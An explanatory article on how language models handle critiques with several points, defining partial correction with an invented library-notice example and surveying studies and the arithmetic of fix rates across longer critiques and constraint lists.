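# Partial correction by language models when a critique raises several problems

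## What is a critique with several points, and what counts as a partial correction?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a request. Users often point out what is wrong with its first answer and ask for a better version. A critique has several points when it raises more than one problem, such as a wrong date, a missing paragraph, and a tone that does not suit the reader. A new version that fixes some of these problems but not others is a partial correction.

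The setting consists of four texts. The task is the instruction for what to write, and the draft is the model's first attempt. The critique is written feedback that identifies problems in the draft and may explain how to fix them. The revision is what the model writes after receiving the draft and the critique. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing factual errors in long answers, describes the same arrangement as three functions. A language model M maps a request x to an answer ŷ, a critic C maps x and ŷ to feedback c, and a refine model R maps x, ŷ and c to a new answer. In that scheme the feedback can be just a score, but a partial correction requires a critique with separate parts, which a score doesn't have.

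Such critiques are most familiar from chat. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *RefineBench*, a benchmark of how well models revise their answers, that about 10 per cent of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of refinement. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, drew 12,298 edit requests from a larger release of the same collection and had a language model split each one into atomic changes, each consisting of a place to alter and the alteration. About half of the requests held one change, a third held two, and the rest three or more. Most were short (a median of 50 characters or fewer), so a typical chat critique is closer to a brief comment than to a review.

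Reviewers of code and of scientific papers write fuller critiques. In code review, a programmer proposes a change, a colleague or an automated tool comments on it, and the programmer revises. One comment may contain several complaints, so in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of automated reviewers on GitHub, a model first extracts a list of valid issues from each comment, then checks later changes to the file for signs that someone addressed them. Scientific reviewers also put several complaints in one paragraph. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that takes a rejected paper with its reviews and must "address every concern raised", except that it must record a concern as unresolved if only a different central contribution would satisfy it.

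Critiques also help to produce training data. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt to have a teacher model judge an answer and explain its key mistake, and another to have it rewrite the answer based on that judgement. Another model can then learn from the revision, including any mistakes it still contains.

### A notice for a library door

An invented case shows the terms at work. The manager of a town library asks a model for a notice to hang on the door. The library closes on Monday 3 March, workmen will fit a new boiler, and they finish on the evening of Monday 10 March. The notice has to mention that the returns box stays open and that the library will charge no fines on books due in the meantime. The model writes this draft:

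> Dear readers, the library will close on Monday 3 March so that we can put in a new boiler. We're sorry for the inconvenience. The returns box by the front door will stay open all week, and we won't charge fines on books that fall due while we are closed. We look forward to seeing you again on Monday 10 March.

The manager replies with a critique:

> We reopen on Tuesday 11 March, not on the Monday. Please get it under 40 words and drop the joke about the coat, which is too chatty for a council notice. It should also say that readers can renew their loans online.

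And the model returns a revision:

> Dear readers, the library will close on Monday 3 March so that we can put in a new boiler, and will reopen on Tuesday 11 March. The returns box by the front door will stay open all week. We apologise for the inconvenience.

A point is one separately checkable problem or request within a critique. The manager's three sentences contain four points: the date, the length, the tone and the online renewals. The revision fixes the date and the tone. The model evidently tried to fix the length too, since it cut the text from 69 words to 47, but it still missed the limit. The revision doesn't mention online renewals. This is an omission, which means the model skipped the point instead of attempting it and getting it wrong.

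The revision also drops the promise about fines, which the manager had asked for and the earlier draft contained. This is a regression, meaning a requirement that the earlier draft met and the revision breaks. Anyone who checks the new notice only against the critique's four points will miss it.

A partial correction, then, is a revision that fixes at least one valid point of a critique and leaves at least one other unfixed. The library notice qualifies with two of each. Nor were the manager's demands impossible to meet together, since a notice of 36 words satisfies all four and keeps the fines:

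The library closes on Monday 3 March for a new boiler and reopens on Tuesday 11 March. Until then readers can still use the returns box and renew loans online, and we will charge no fines.

By this definition, a critique with a single point can never lead to a partial correction, which limits what some experiments can show. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted one flaw in a sound answer and then gave feedback at three levels of detail: how to fix the flaw, what the flaw was, or only that the answer was wrong. In the notice example, these would be "we reopen on Tuesday 11 March", "the reopening date is wrong" and "this isn't right". This design measures well whether a model can use feedback, but not whether it uses all of it, because each answer has only one flaw.

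The number of points a revision fixes depends partly on how the critique is divided, and researchers divide critiques differently. The manager's remark about the joke could count as one point or as two (delete the joke, make the register formal). If it counts as two, the revision fixes three of five points instead of two of four. The annotation prompt in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of reviews at a large machine-learning conference, requires a separate entry for each weakness, with the exact words that express it, even where several weaknesses share a paragraph. Lee and colleagues avoid having to divide a critique by starting from a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answer and turning each unmet item into feedback.

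The other decision is how much repair counts as fixing a point. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, a position paper that tests its proposals on synthetic programs, counts a concern as fixed only if every check that belongs to it passes. In the paper's example, a reviewer notes that a function accepts the quantity −3, although it should accept only positive quantities. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, so it passes a test of the reviewer's example although the fault remains. By the same reasoning, a notice of 47 words fails the length point, however much shorter it has become. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more lenient in *Seq@K*, a study of models that retry tasks after feedback. They class a revision as addressing "some" of the feedback if it meets even one request partly. A notice cut to 47 words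 and otherwise unchanged would fall into this middle category, but it fixes no point and so is not a partial correction in the stricter sense.

Whichever threshold a researcher picks, the evidence has to come from the revision itself. Alenezi stresses that closing a discussion thread does not repair code, and a reviewer's silence is weak evidence too. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 22 machine-written papers and their revisions. Two of its authors checked 117 complaints that reviewers had made in the first round and not repeated in the next, and agreed on an improvement in only 81 of them.

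### Two ways to count

Suppose a study collects N revisions. Revision number i answers a critique with nᵢ valid points and fixes fᵢ of them. The per-point fix rate is the share of all points that the revisions fix:

per-point fix rate = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)

The all-points fix rate is the share of revisions that fix every point of their critique:

all-points fix rate = (number of revisions with fᵢ = nᵢ) / N

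The invented outcomes below show what might happen if the library manager sent the same draft and critique to the model ten times. The top row is the revision quoted above.

| Revision | Date | Length | Tone | Renewals | Points fixed | All four fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | no |
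| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | no |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | no |
| 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 10 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | no |

The revisions of the ten notices fix 32 of 40 points, a per-point fix rate of 80 per cent. Three revisions fix every point, so the all-points fix rate is 30 per cent, and the other seven are partial corrections. The all-points rate is the relevant one for a manager who wants to print the notice without further editing, while an editor who will finish the corrections by hand may care more about the per-point rate.

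Published studies mostly report measures similar to these, but the differences can change a result substantially. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports, revise those reports. Its incorporation rate is the share of targeted points that a revision fully covers, calculated for each revision and then averaged. If a model fixes the only point in one critique and three of the nine points in another, pooling the points gives 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. Averaging the two revisions gives 67 per cent, because the one-point critique counts as much as the nine-point one.

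Lee and colleagues score a revision against the whole checklist for its task, about ten items on average, and not only against the items that the feedback mentioned. They report the percentage of items met and, as a stricter score, whether the answer meets all of them. If a draft meets seven items out of ten, and the revision keeps those and fixes one of the three that the critique listed, its accuracy is 80 per cent, mostly from items the draft already met, while its per-point fix rate is 33 per cent. A revision that fixes every point but breaks one old item fails the strict score, although it would count as a success in the all-points fix rate.

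Neither fix rate counts regressions, so they need their own measure. Chen and colleagues use a break rate, which is the share of requirements at least partly met by the previous version that the new version meets less well. The library draft had met four of the manager's original requirements (the closing date, the boiler, the returns box and the fines) and the revision lost one, so the break rate was 25 per cent.

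Partial correction is easy to confuse with three other failures. A model may return the draft unchanged, as some of the models that Yen and colleagues tested did on programming tasks. It may change things that nobody asked it to change, which *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) calls over-editing and illustrates with repairs that wrap a nearly correct function in new defensive checks. Or it may follow a mistaken point. If the manager had misread the calendar and asked for Wednesday 12 March, a model that complied would have introduced an error into the notice. For this reason the definitions include only valid points, and Yen and colleagues likewise discard invalid requests, such as a test that contradicts the task, before they classify a revision.

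### Points and instructions

A point in a critique is much like an instruction. "Get it under 40 words" could appear unchanged in the original request, where researchers would call it a constraint, meaning a checkable requirement in a prompt, such as a length limit or a required word. In both cases the model reads a list of demands and produces one text that should satisfy them all, and a person, a program or a judge model (a language model that decides whether an output meets a requirement) can check each item. Few studies vary the number or order of the points in a critique, but many vary the number of constraints in a prompt, and their results bear on revision only because of this similarity.

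One important difference between revising from a critique and following a list of instructions is that a draft already exists. A model following instructions writes every sentence with the list in view, whereas a model revising a draft can copy from it. Copying leaves the joke and the wrong date in place. To fix them, the model has to find the passage each point refers to and change the wording. A point that asks for something new, such as the renewals, has no corresponding passage in the draft.

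The other difference is that the revision must also keep what was right in the draft. In Chen and colleagues' test, a successful revision has to address the points raised and preserve the unrelated content. An instruction list normally spells out what its author will check, but a critique covers only what went wrong, so the requirements that the draft already met still apply even though nobody repeats them. The manager listed four points, but the revision had to meet eight requirements, half of which the critique didn't mention. These unmentioned requirements can also conflict with the points raised. Here, the word limit called for cuts, and the sentence about the fines was easy to cut because nobody had complained about it.

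## How often do models fix only some of the points?

Several research groups have given models a flawed draft with feedback on it and counted what the revisions fixed. These experiments measure revision directly, so they don't rely on an analogy between a critique and a list of instructions. Their results can't be combined into one figure, because the feedback ranges from a single complaint to a full set of peer reviews and the measures differ.

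### One flaw, one complaint

Models sometimes leave a point unfixed because they can't fix it, and they would also fail if it were the only point in the critique. A useful baseline is therefore how often they fix a single flaw when the critique mentions nothing else.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this on 500 difficult requests, mainly in programming, mathematics and logic. They took answers from o3, a strong OpenAI model, and had another model make four flawed versions of each. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one, and one inverted a logical condition. This gave 2,000 drafts with one known flaw each. In one example, a database command that should remove only inactive users is missing its condition, so it removes every user. Annotators checked a sample of 64 drafts and confirmed that the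 damage had made 92 per cent of them wrong.

Two models then revised the drafts, and a third, stronger model judged whether each flaw was gone. When the feedback explained how to fix the flaw, Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two, removed it from 95.6 per cent of the drafts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 77.9 per cent according to the paper's text and 80.8 per cent according to its tables. Less specific feedback helped less in a smaller run. The rates for Gemini and Qwen were about 93 and 66 per cent when the feedback named the problem without giving the remedy, and about 90 and 60 per cent when it only called the answer wrong.

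Both models also tried to improve the drafts without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash still removed 86.3 per cent of the flaws, and Qwen3-8B removed 42.7 per cent. Feedback added only nine percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, because a capable model often finds errors by rereading. But rereading doesn't reveal what else the critic wants. In the library example, a careful model might have spotted the wrong reopening date unaided, since the manager's original request said that the workmen would finish on the Monday evening. Nothing in the draft or the request would have led it to mention online renewals, so it could only get that point from the critique.

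The rates were lower on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 1,000 cases from a public collection of chats in which a user had complained about an answer. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89 per cent of the complaints when it was shown them and 70 per cent when it was not. Qwen3-8B resolved 53 per cent when shown them and 26 per cent when not.

These figures are much less reliable than those for planted flaws. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure the judge model's agreement with human annotators, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted flaws and only 0.24 for the real complaints, in a sample of 63. A planted flaw has a known right answer, whereas a user who writes "are you sure?" doesn't say what would settle the matter. The 53 per cent could therefore be much too high or much too low.

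The researchers also kept only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. This excluded cases such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan, though many points in ordinary critiques are personal in this way. A real complaint can contain more than one point. The judge's five-step scale included a grade for answers that address some of the feedback but miss key parts, but the published rates are based on a separate yes-or-no verdict, so they don't show how common such answers were.

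### Feedback with several requests

Yen and colleagues come closest to counting partial corrections. In their experiments, a model attempts a task and a checker decides whether the attempt passes. For code the checker is a set of tests. For text it is usually a judge model with a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. If the attempt fails, the model receives feedback and tries again, normally with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view, until it passes or runs out of attempts. Seq@K is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts:

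Seq@K = (1/N) × Σᵢ E[max(V(yᵢ₁), …, V(yᵢₖ))]

Here N is the number of tasks, yᵢ₁ to yᵢₖ are the successive attempts at task i, V is 1 for an attempt that passes and 0 for one that fails, and E is the average over repeated runs. The more familiar measure Pass@K has the same formula, but the model makes its K attempts independently, without feedback.

A success rate of this kind doesn't measure how much of the feedback each revision used. The researchers therefore collected revisions from four benchmarks: AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complicated instructions; CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge; and the Python coding sets HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro. For each revision, Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, listed the changes requested in the feedback and recorded whether the revision made each one fully, partly or not at all, with a quotation as evidence.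 It couldn't see which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed.

Of the 842 revisions with at least one valid request, 186 (22 per cent) met none of the requests, 289 (34 per cent) met at least one in full or in part but not all in full, and 367 (44 per cent) met every request in full. Among the 656 revisions that met at least one request in full or in part, 44 per cent did not meet all of them in full.

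As the 47-word library notice showed, the middle group also includes revisions that only kept what the previous attempt had already got right, because the annotator counted those requests as met. Since every partial correction in the strict sense falls into this group, partial corrections make up at most 34 per cent of this sample.

The 44 per cent figure is closer to the rate at which models fix every point, but it includes critiques with only one request. Yen and colleagues don't break the figures down by the number or order of requests. The rate for critiques with several requests is probably lower, since a model given only one has no others to overlook, but the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

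The sample also gives more weight to tasks on which models got stuck, because a run ends as soon as an attempt passes. A model that succeeds on its second attempt contributes one revision, while a model that fails all five attempts contributes four. The results also depend on which models are included, because some resubmit unchanged work more often than others. On the coding tasks, 48 per cent of the revised attempts by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the revisions that met none of the requests must be such resubmissions.

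About a third of the revisions the annotator labelled came from coding tasks, where the feedback showed at most two failed tests, each with the function call, the expected output and the actual output. Two failed tests can easily come from one mistake in the code, so these cases provide little evidence about critiques with many separate points.

A language model produced all the labels. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of 165 revisions and chose the same category for 80 per cent of them, which is good agreement (kappa 0.73). On CLBench DKR, where critiques were most open to interpretation, kappa was only 0.53. Every quotation the annotator gave as evidence appears in the revision, so none was invented, though the annotator could still have misread some. Three of the models under test were Claude models, and no human labelled the sample.

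### How many failed criteria get repaired?

Yen and colleagues also tracked individual grading criteria on CLBench DKR. They define *criterion repair* as the share of the criteria a model's first attempt failed that were met in the best of its five attempts (the one that met the most criteria). They pooled this share over five models with 30 tasks each.

Models fixed 73.8 per cent of the failed criteria when the critic could see the grading rubric, but 36.8 per cent when it couldn't. They fixed about as many, 36.5 per cent, by trying again with no feedback. When told only that an attempt had failed, they fixed 34.4 per cent.

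Models may have fixed everything the uninformed critic complained about despite the low figure, since much of that was evidently not what the graders were looking for. Users decide what counts in their own critiques, so the rate with the informed critic is the better guide to how models respond to feedback from someone who knows what they want.

The results with the informed critic also illustrate how far a per-point measure can differ from an all-points one:

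| Model | Failed criteria repaired | Tasks solved completely within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 72.2% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the five models fixed 70 to 77 per cent of the criteria it had failed, but none solved more than half of the 30 tasks. Almost all of the solved tasks needed a revision, since no model solved more than two on its first attempt. The table is a poor basis for ranking the models because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 criticised their own work, while GPT-5.2 criticised the work of the other three.

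Criterion repair also differs somewhat from a per-point fix rate. It is based on the best of several attempts, so a single revision would do worse. A critic that has seen the rubric may still leave out some failed criteria, so the unrepaired quarter may include criteria that no critique mentioned.

### Checklists of ten items

Lee and colleagues report much higher rates of complete repair. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in eleven fields, from mathematics to law, each with a checklist of about ten items. Experts with doctorates judged 96 per cent of a sample of these items appropriate. In what the researchers call guided refinement, GPT-4.1 checks each answer, and the model is then told which items its answer failed. The model has five turns, one for the original answer and four for revisions. The figures below use the stricter score, under which an answer passes only if it meets the whole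 checklist.

| Model | Turn 1 (first answer) | Turn 2 (one revision) | Turn 5 (four revisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

Claude Opus 4.1 finished nearly every task, and several other models came close, including OpenAI's o3-mini at 98.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.7 per cent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Some language models can therefore work through a list of corrections, at least when each item is clear and the model gets several chances.

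After only one revision, the results are more mixed. The pass rates give a rough estimate of how often models fixed every point. If every answer that passed at turn 1 still passed at turn 2, Claude Opus 4.1 completely repaired 77 per cent of its failing answers (63.0 of 81.3 percentage points), GPT-5 repaired 51 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B repaired 15 per cent. The remaining answers were not necessarily partial corrections, since some revisions may have fixed nothing and others may have fixed every point but caused a regression.

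GPT-5's first answers were better than those of Claude Opus 4.1, but it gained less from feedback and still failed on a fifth of the tasks after four revisions. The researchers limited the output of reasoning models, including GPT-5, to 10,000 tokens by default (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). This limit might have hurt GPT-5, since a model that reasons at length before it writes could reach it, but Claude Opus 4.1 is also a reasoning model and did well.

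This design makes full correction easier than most real critiques do. The feedback lists the exact items the grader will check, so a model never has to guess what a remark means or how far to go. Any item the model misses also returns in the next message, usually in a shorter list, until the model meets it or the turns run out. The turn 5 figures therefore reflect these repeated reminders as much as the model's thoroughness, and the turn 2 figures are closer to what a user sees after one critique.

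Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which the feedback covered only half of the checklist. Models addressed the items they received accurately and made little progress on the others. Such a revision leaves many problems in the answer, but it isn't a partial correction, because the model fixed the points in the critique and the critic left out the rest. Anyone who judges revisions by the overall quality of the result can easily mistake this for partial correction.

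### Reviews of whole papers

A set of peer reviews raises more points than a chat message, and many of them take real work to answer. Researchers have counted how many of these points models address in two quite different systems.

*LLM-REVal* simulates a conference in which one AI agent writes and revises papers while another plays three reviewers and the officials above them. DeepSeek-V3 used the reviews to revise the 22 machine-written papers mentioned earlier, which had scored too low for acceptance. People then compared the drafts with the revisions, setting aside 56 complaints that no change of wording could have met. For each of the other 174, they checked whether the relevant paragraphs had improved, and found that they had in 81 cases (47 per cent). On average, a paper had about eight complaints that rewriting could address, and the revision improved on fewer than four of them.

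Fixing a point is a stricter standard than improving on it, so the rate of fixes can only be the same or lower. The system's agent also predicts the results of experiments instead of running them, so unlike a human author, it had no honest way to respond to a request for more evidence. DeepSeek-V3 was not a leading model even when the paper appeared, and it revised the text in one pass. The 47 per cent therefore reflects how a modest model handled long reviews, and it covers only 22 papers.

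The simulated reviewers still raised the average score of these papers from 5.79 to 6.09, past the threshold of 6, and after one more round of revision every machine-written paper had been accepted. A higher score after a revision is therefore weak evidence that the revision addressed every complaint.

*AppliedScientist* describes a more capable system that works on a paper's code as well as its text. In each round, it changes the code in response to feedback, runs new experiments and updates the manuscript. A separate AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then reviews the new one, and that review becomes the feedback for the next round. The researchers ran this for five rounds on 30 papers that a major machine-learning conference had rejected or only narrowly accepted.

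Reviewers raised two kinds of weakness. The system resolved 128 of 150 problems of execution, such as missing comparisons, thin evidence and unclear writing (85.3 per cent). It resolved 2 of 18 problems with the idea, meaning a lack of novelty or significance (11.1 per cent). Overall, it resolved 130 of 168 (77 per cent).

The low rate for problems with the idea is largely due to the rule that a paper's central contribution must stay. The objections were mostly sound. The researchers traced 17 that remained in the final reviews of 13 papers and found that 14 cited specific earlier work. All 23 works cited existed and supported the objection. Thirteen of the 30 papers thus ended with at least one objection to the idea still open, even though the system had resolved more than three quarters of all weaknesses. These open objections matter more than the overall rate to an author who needs every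 reviewer's agreement.

These rates are cumulative over five rounds, each with a fresh review, so they are comparable to the turn 5 figures of Lee and colleagues, not to the result of a single revision. The paper's main text doesn't explain who decided that a weakness was resolved. An independent automated reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.50 and the best version of each an average of 6.15. This supports the claim that the papers got better, but as the simulated conference showed, higher scores are weak evidence of how many complaints remained.

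The difference between 47 and 85 per cent does not show that models improved greatly between the two studies, because the systems and the measures also differed. One system rewrote text once, while the other ran experiments over five rounds. One study counted passages that had improved, and the other counted weaknesses that were gone.

### Comments on code

Code review seems well suited to studying partial correction, since a reviewer often leaves several comments on one change and tests can check each repair. However, some research on automated revision takes one comment at a time. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli, 2026) tested five language models, including LLaMA 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3, on real reviews from GitHub. Each case consisted of one Java method, one review comment with markers around the lines it referred to, and the programmer's own revision. A model's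 revision counted as correct only if it matched the programmer's exactly.

This design can't detect a partial correction. Even if a comment contained two requests, a revision that met only one would count as wrong, and so would a good repair that the model wrote in its own way. Earlier tools of this kind, scored on the same basis, reached exact-match rates of between 11 and 44 per cent, but those rates don't measure the share of comments that the tools addressed.

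Pirouzkhah and colleagues took cases that a model had solved and rewrote the code without changing what it did, for instance by renaming variables or wrapping the method in an error handler that had no effect. The comment and the required repair stayed the same. The share of correct revisions fell by up to 45.3 per cent, and models failed most often when the changes were close to the lines that needed repair.

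So a model may fix a point in one draft and miss the same point in another that differs only in form. When a model misses one of four points, either the length of the list or the form of the draft could be the cause. Separating these causes would require testing the same point on the same draft, once by itself and once among others. Neither the single-flaw test nor the longer critiques above make that comparison.

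### Do models fix only the first point?

None of these studies supports the stronger claim, sometimes made about partial correction, that the model fixes the first point of a critique and ignores the rest. None recorded where the fixed points appeared in the critique, and several can't test the claim because they used only one point.

Lee and colleagues write that reasoning models "repeatedly fix only the aspects they initially addressed", but they are describing models that tried to improve their answers without any feedback. These models had no list of points, so they can't have been skipping the later ones. The remark rests on an analysis of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning became 69.7 per cent shorter after the first turn and contained far less checking of its own work. With feedback, DeepSeek-R1 went from passing 8.1 per cent of tasks to 57.6 per cent after one revision and 91.4 per cent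 after four. Without feedback, it ended at 7.9 per cent.

The simulated conference provides better evidence, which suggests instead that the model went beyond the first point in some reviews. There were 22 papers with three reviewers each, for a total of 66 reviews, and the model improved 81 complaints. If it had dealt with only the first point in each review, it could have improved at most 66, and if it had dealt with only the first complaint about each paper, at most 22.

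Results from the other experiments also count against the claim, although they don't refute it. If Claude Opus 4.1 had fixed only one checklist item in each revision, it could have reached its pass rate after one revision only if about three quarters of its failing answers had missed exactly one of roughly ten items. That is unlikely but possible, since the pass rates don't show how many items each answer had missed. Similarly, a model that always stopped after the first request could have met all the feedback in 44 per cent of the revisions that Yen and colleagues annotated only if at least 44 per cent of the messages contained a single request.

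None of the counts above rules out a weaker claim, that models fix early points more often than late ones. A model could fix several points from each review and still favour those near the top. Testing this would require moving the same points to different places in the critique, which none of these studies did.

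## Why does fixing everything get harder as the number of points grows?

A model responding to a critique with ten points has ten chances to miss something, so the rate at which it fixes every point falls as critiques get longer, even if it handles each point as well as before. This effect is arithmetic and also applies to lists of constraints. The model may also handle each point less well when there are many of them. Only experiments can show whether it does, and most have varied the number of constraints in a prompt rather than the number of points in a critique.

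### The arithmetic

Suppose a model fixes each of n points with probability p, and its success on one point doesn't depend on its success on another. Then

all-points fix rate = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

In the single-flaw test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the flaw 95.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 77.9 per cent. If those rates held for every point of a five-point critique, Gemini would fix all five in 0.956⁵ ≈ 80 per cent of its revisions, and Qwen in 0.779⁵ ≈ 29 per cent. The table extends the calculation to critiques of other lengths, and only its figures for one point are measured.

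| Points in the critique | All fixed, if p = 95.6% | All fixed, if p = 77.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 78% |
| 2 | 91% | 61% |
| 3 | 87% | 47% |
| 5 | 80% | 29% |
| 8 | 70% | 14% |
| 10 | 64% | 8% |

The two models' rates of fixing everything differ by 18 percentage points on a one-point critique and by 51 on a five-point critique. Small gains in p also matter more when the critique is long. If Gemini missed half as many flaws, its rate of fixing everything would rise from 96 to 98 per cent on a one-point critique and from 64 to 80 per cent on a ten-point critique.

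Points differ in difficulty, so the general formula multiplies a separate rate for each: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. In the invented set of ten library notices, the revisions fixed the date nine times, the length five times, the tone ten times and the renewals eight times. Multiplying these rates gives 36 per cent. Using the average rate of 80 per cent for all four points gives 41 per cent, which is too high, because the product of unequal rates is always smaller than their average multiplied by itself the same number of times.

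Only three of the ten notices (30 per cent) fixed everything, so the four points weren't quite independent. Even without independence, the individual rates limit what the all-points fix rate can be:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ all-points fix rate ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The upper limit holds because a revision that fixes everything must fix the hardest point. The lower limit holds because all other revisions miss at least one point, and their share can't exceed the sum of the points' miss rates. If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For the notices, the limits are 20 and 50 per cent.

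If a model fixes each of five points 95.6 per cent of the time, it must fix all five in between 78 and 95.6 per cent of revisions. If the fixes were independent, the figure would be 80 per cent, close to the bottom of that range, so independence is nearly the worst case for a model that seldom misses a point. If the model fixes each point 77.9 per cent of the time, the range is 0 to 77.9 per cent, and the per-point rate alone is a very poor guide to how many revisions fix all five.

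The position within the range depends on how the misses overlap. For two points with the same rate p,

share of revisions that fix both = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between success on one point and success on the other. At p = 80 per cent, a model fixes both points in 64 per cent of its revisions if φ is 0, in 72 per cent if φ is 0.5, and in 80 per cent if φ is 1. In the last case the model always fixes both or neither, so it never produces a partial correction. Positive correlation thus raises the all-points fix rate for a given per-point rate, by gathering the misses into fewer revisions.

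Differences in difficulty between drafts are enough to make fixes positively correlated. Suppose a model fixes 95 per cent of the points on easy drafts and 65 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average is 80 per cent, so if fixes were independent, it would fix all of five points in 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of its revisions. It would actually do so in 44 per cent, most of them on easy drafts. Returning a draft unchanged has the same effect, because the model then misses every point. Negative correlation arises when fixing one point makes another harder to fix, as when the library manager asked for a shorter notice and an extra sentence about renewals.

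### Does each constraint get harder in a longer list?

Testing whether p itself falls requires changing the number of items while keeping the rest of the task the same. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) did this by attaching between one and ten constraints to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about how to get a good night's sleep. A constraint might set the exact number of bullet points, a minimum length or a list of words to avoid. They mapped the conflicts between 15 types of constraint and combined only compatible ones. A program checked every constraint in every answer.

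The first three columns below are their measurements for six of the ten models. The last two are calculated from those measurements using pⁿ, with n = 10.

| Model | One constraint alone | Each of ten | All ten | pⁿ from the rate alone | pⁿ from the rate for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
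| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 38% | 60% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The strongest models meet each constraint almost as often when given ten as when given one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate per constraint fell by only two percentage points, yet it met all ten in fewer than half of its answers, mostly because the small chances of missing each one compound. Qwen2.5-72B also became much less reliable on each constraint as the number grew. It matched Claude on a single constraint, and had it kept that rate, it would have met all ten in about 60 per cent of its answers instead of 2 per cent. Performance on one constraint is therefore a poor predictor of performance on many.

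Harada and colleagues tested independence more carefully than in the table, by multiplying a separate success rate for each type of constraint. Across six models, their predictions of how often a model would satisfy all ten constraints were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used the rates for constraints given alone, but by only two when they used the rates for the same constraints given alongside nine others. So failures within an answer were close to independent, but the presence of other constraints lowered the individual success rates.

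The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the number of constraints n as its only input:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × n

Here P is the share of answers that meet every constraint, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. On tasks and combinations of constraints it hadn't been fitted to, the formula's predictions were off by about four percentage points at five constraints and two at ten, even though it doesn't account for which constraints are in the prompt. It was less accurate for lists longer than those it was fitted to. When it was fitted only to lists of up to five constraints, its prediction for ten was off by 15 points. Fitting it to lists of up to nine reduced that error to three points. Results from short lists therefore don't reliably predict results on long ones.

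An average rate can also hide one constraint that has become almost impossible to meet. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for short Python programs that followed up to six style rules. With all six in force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80 per cent of the rules on average. If it had met each rule independently at that rate, 26 per cent of its programs would have met all six (0.80⁶), but only 1 per cent did. The cause was mainly the limit of 79 characters per line, which Claude kept to in 97 per cent of its programs when it was the only rule and in 2 per cent when all six applied. The share of programs that met every rule therefore couldn't exceed 2 per cent. GPT-4o had no rule with such a low rate and met all six in 68 per cent of its programs.

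How answers are checked matters more as lists get longer. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the writing answers that the program had already checked. At five constraints, the judge passed 81.5 per cent of the answers as complete and the program passed 57.4 per cent. At ten, the judge passed 65.7 per cent and the program 21.3 per cent, so the judge's pass rates missed much of the decline. Exact letter and word counts are hard to verify by reading, so a judge may do better on a point such as "mention online renewals". Even so, many studies of revision use judge models, and their all-points rates for long critiques could be too high for the same reason.

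### Harder constraints and longer lists

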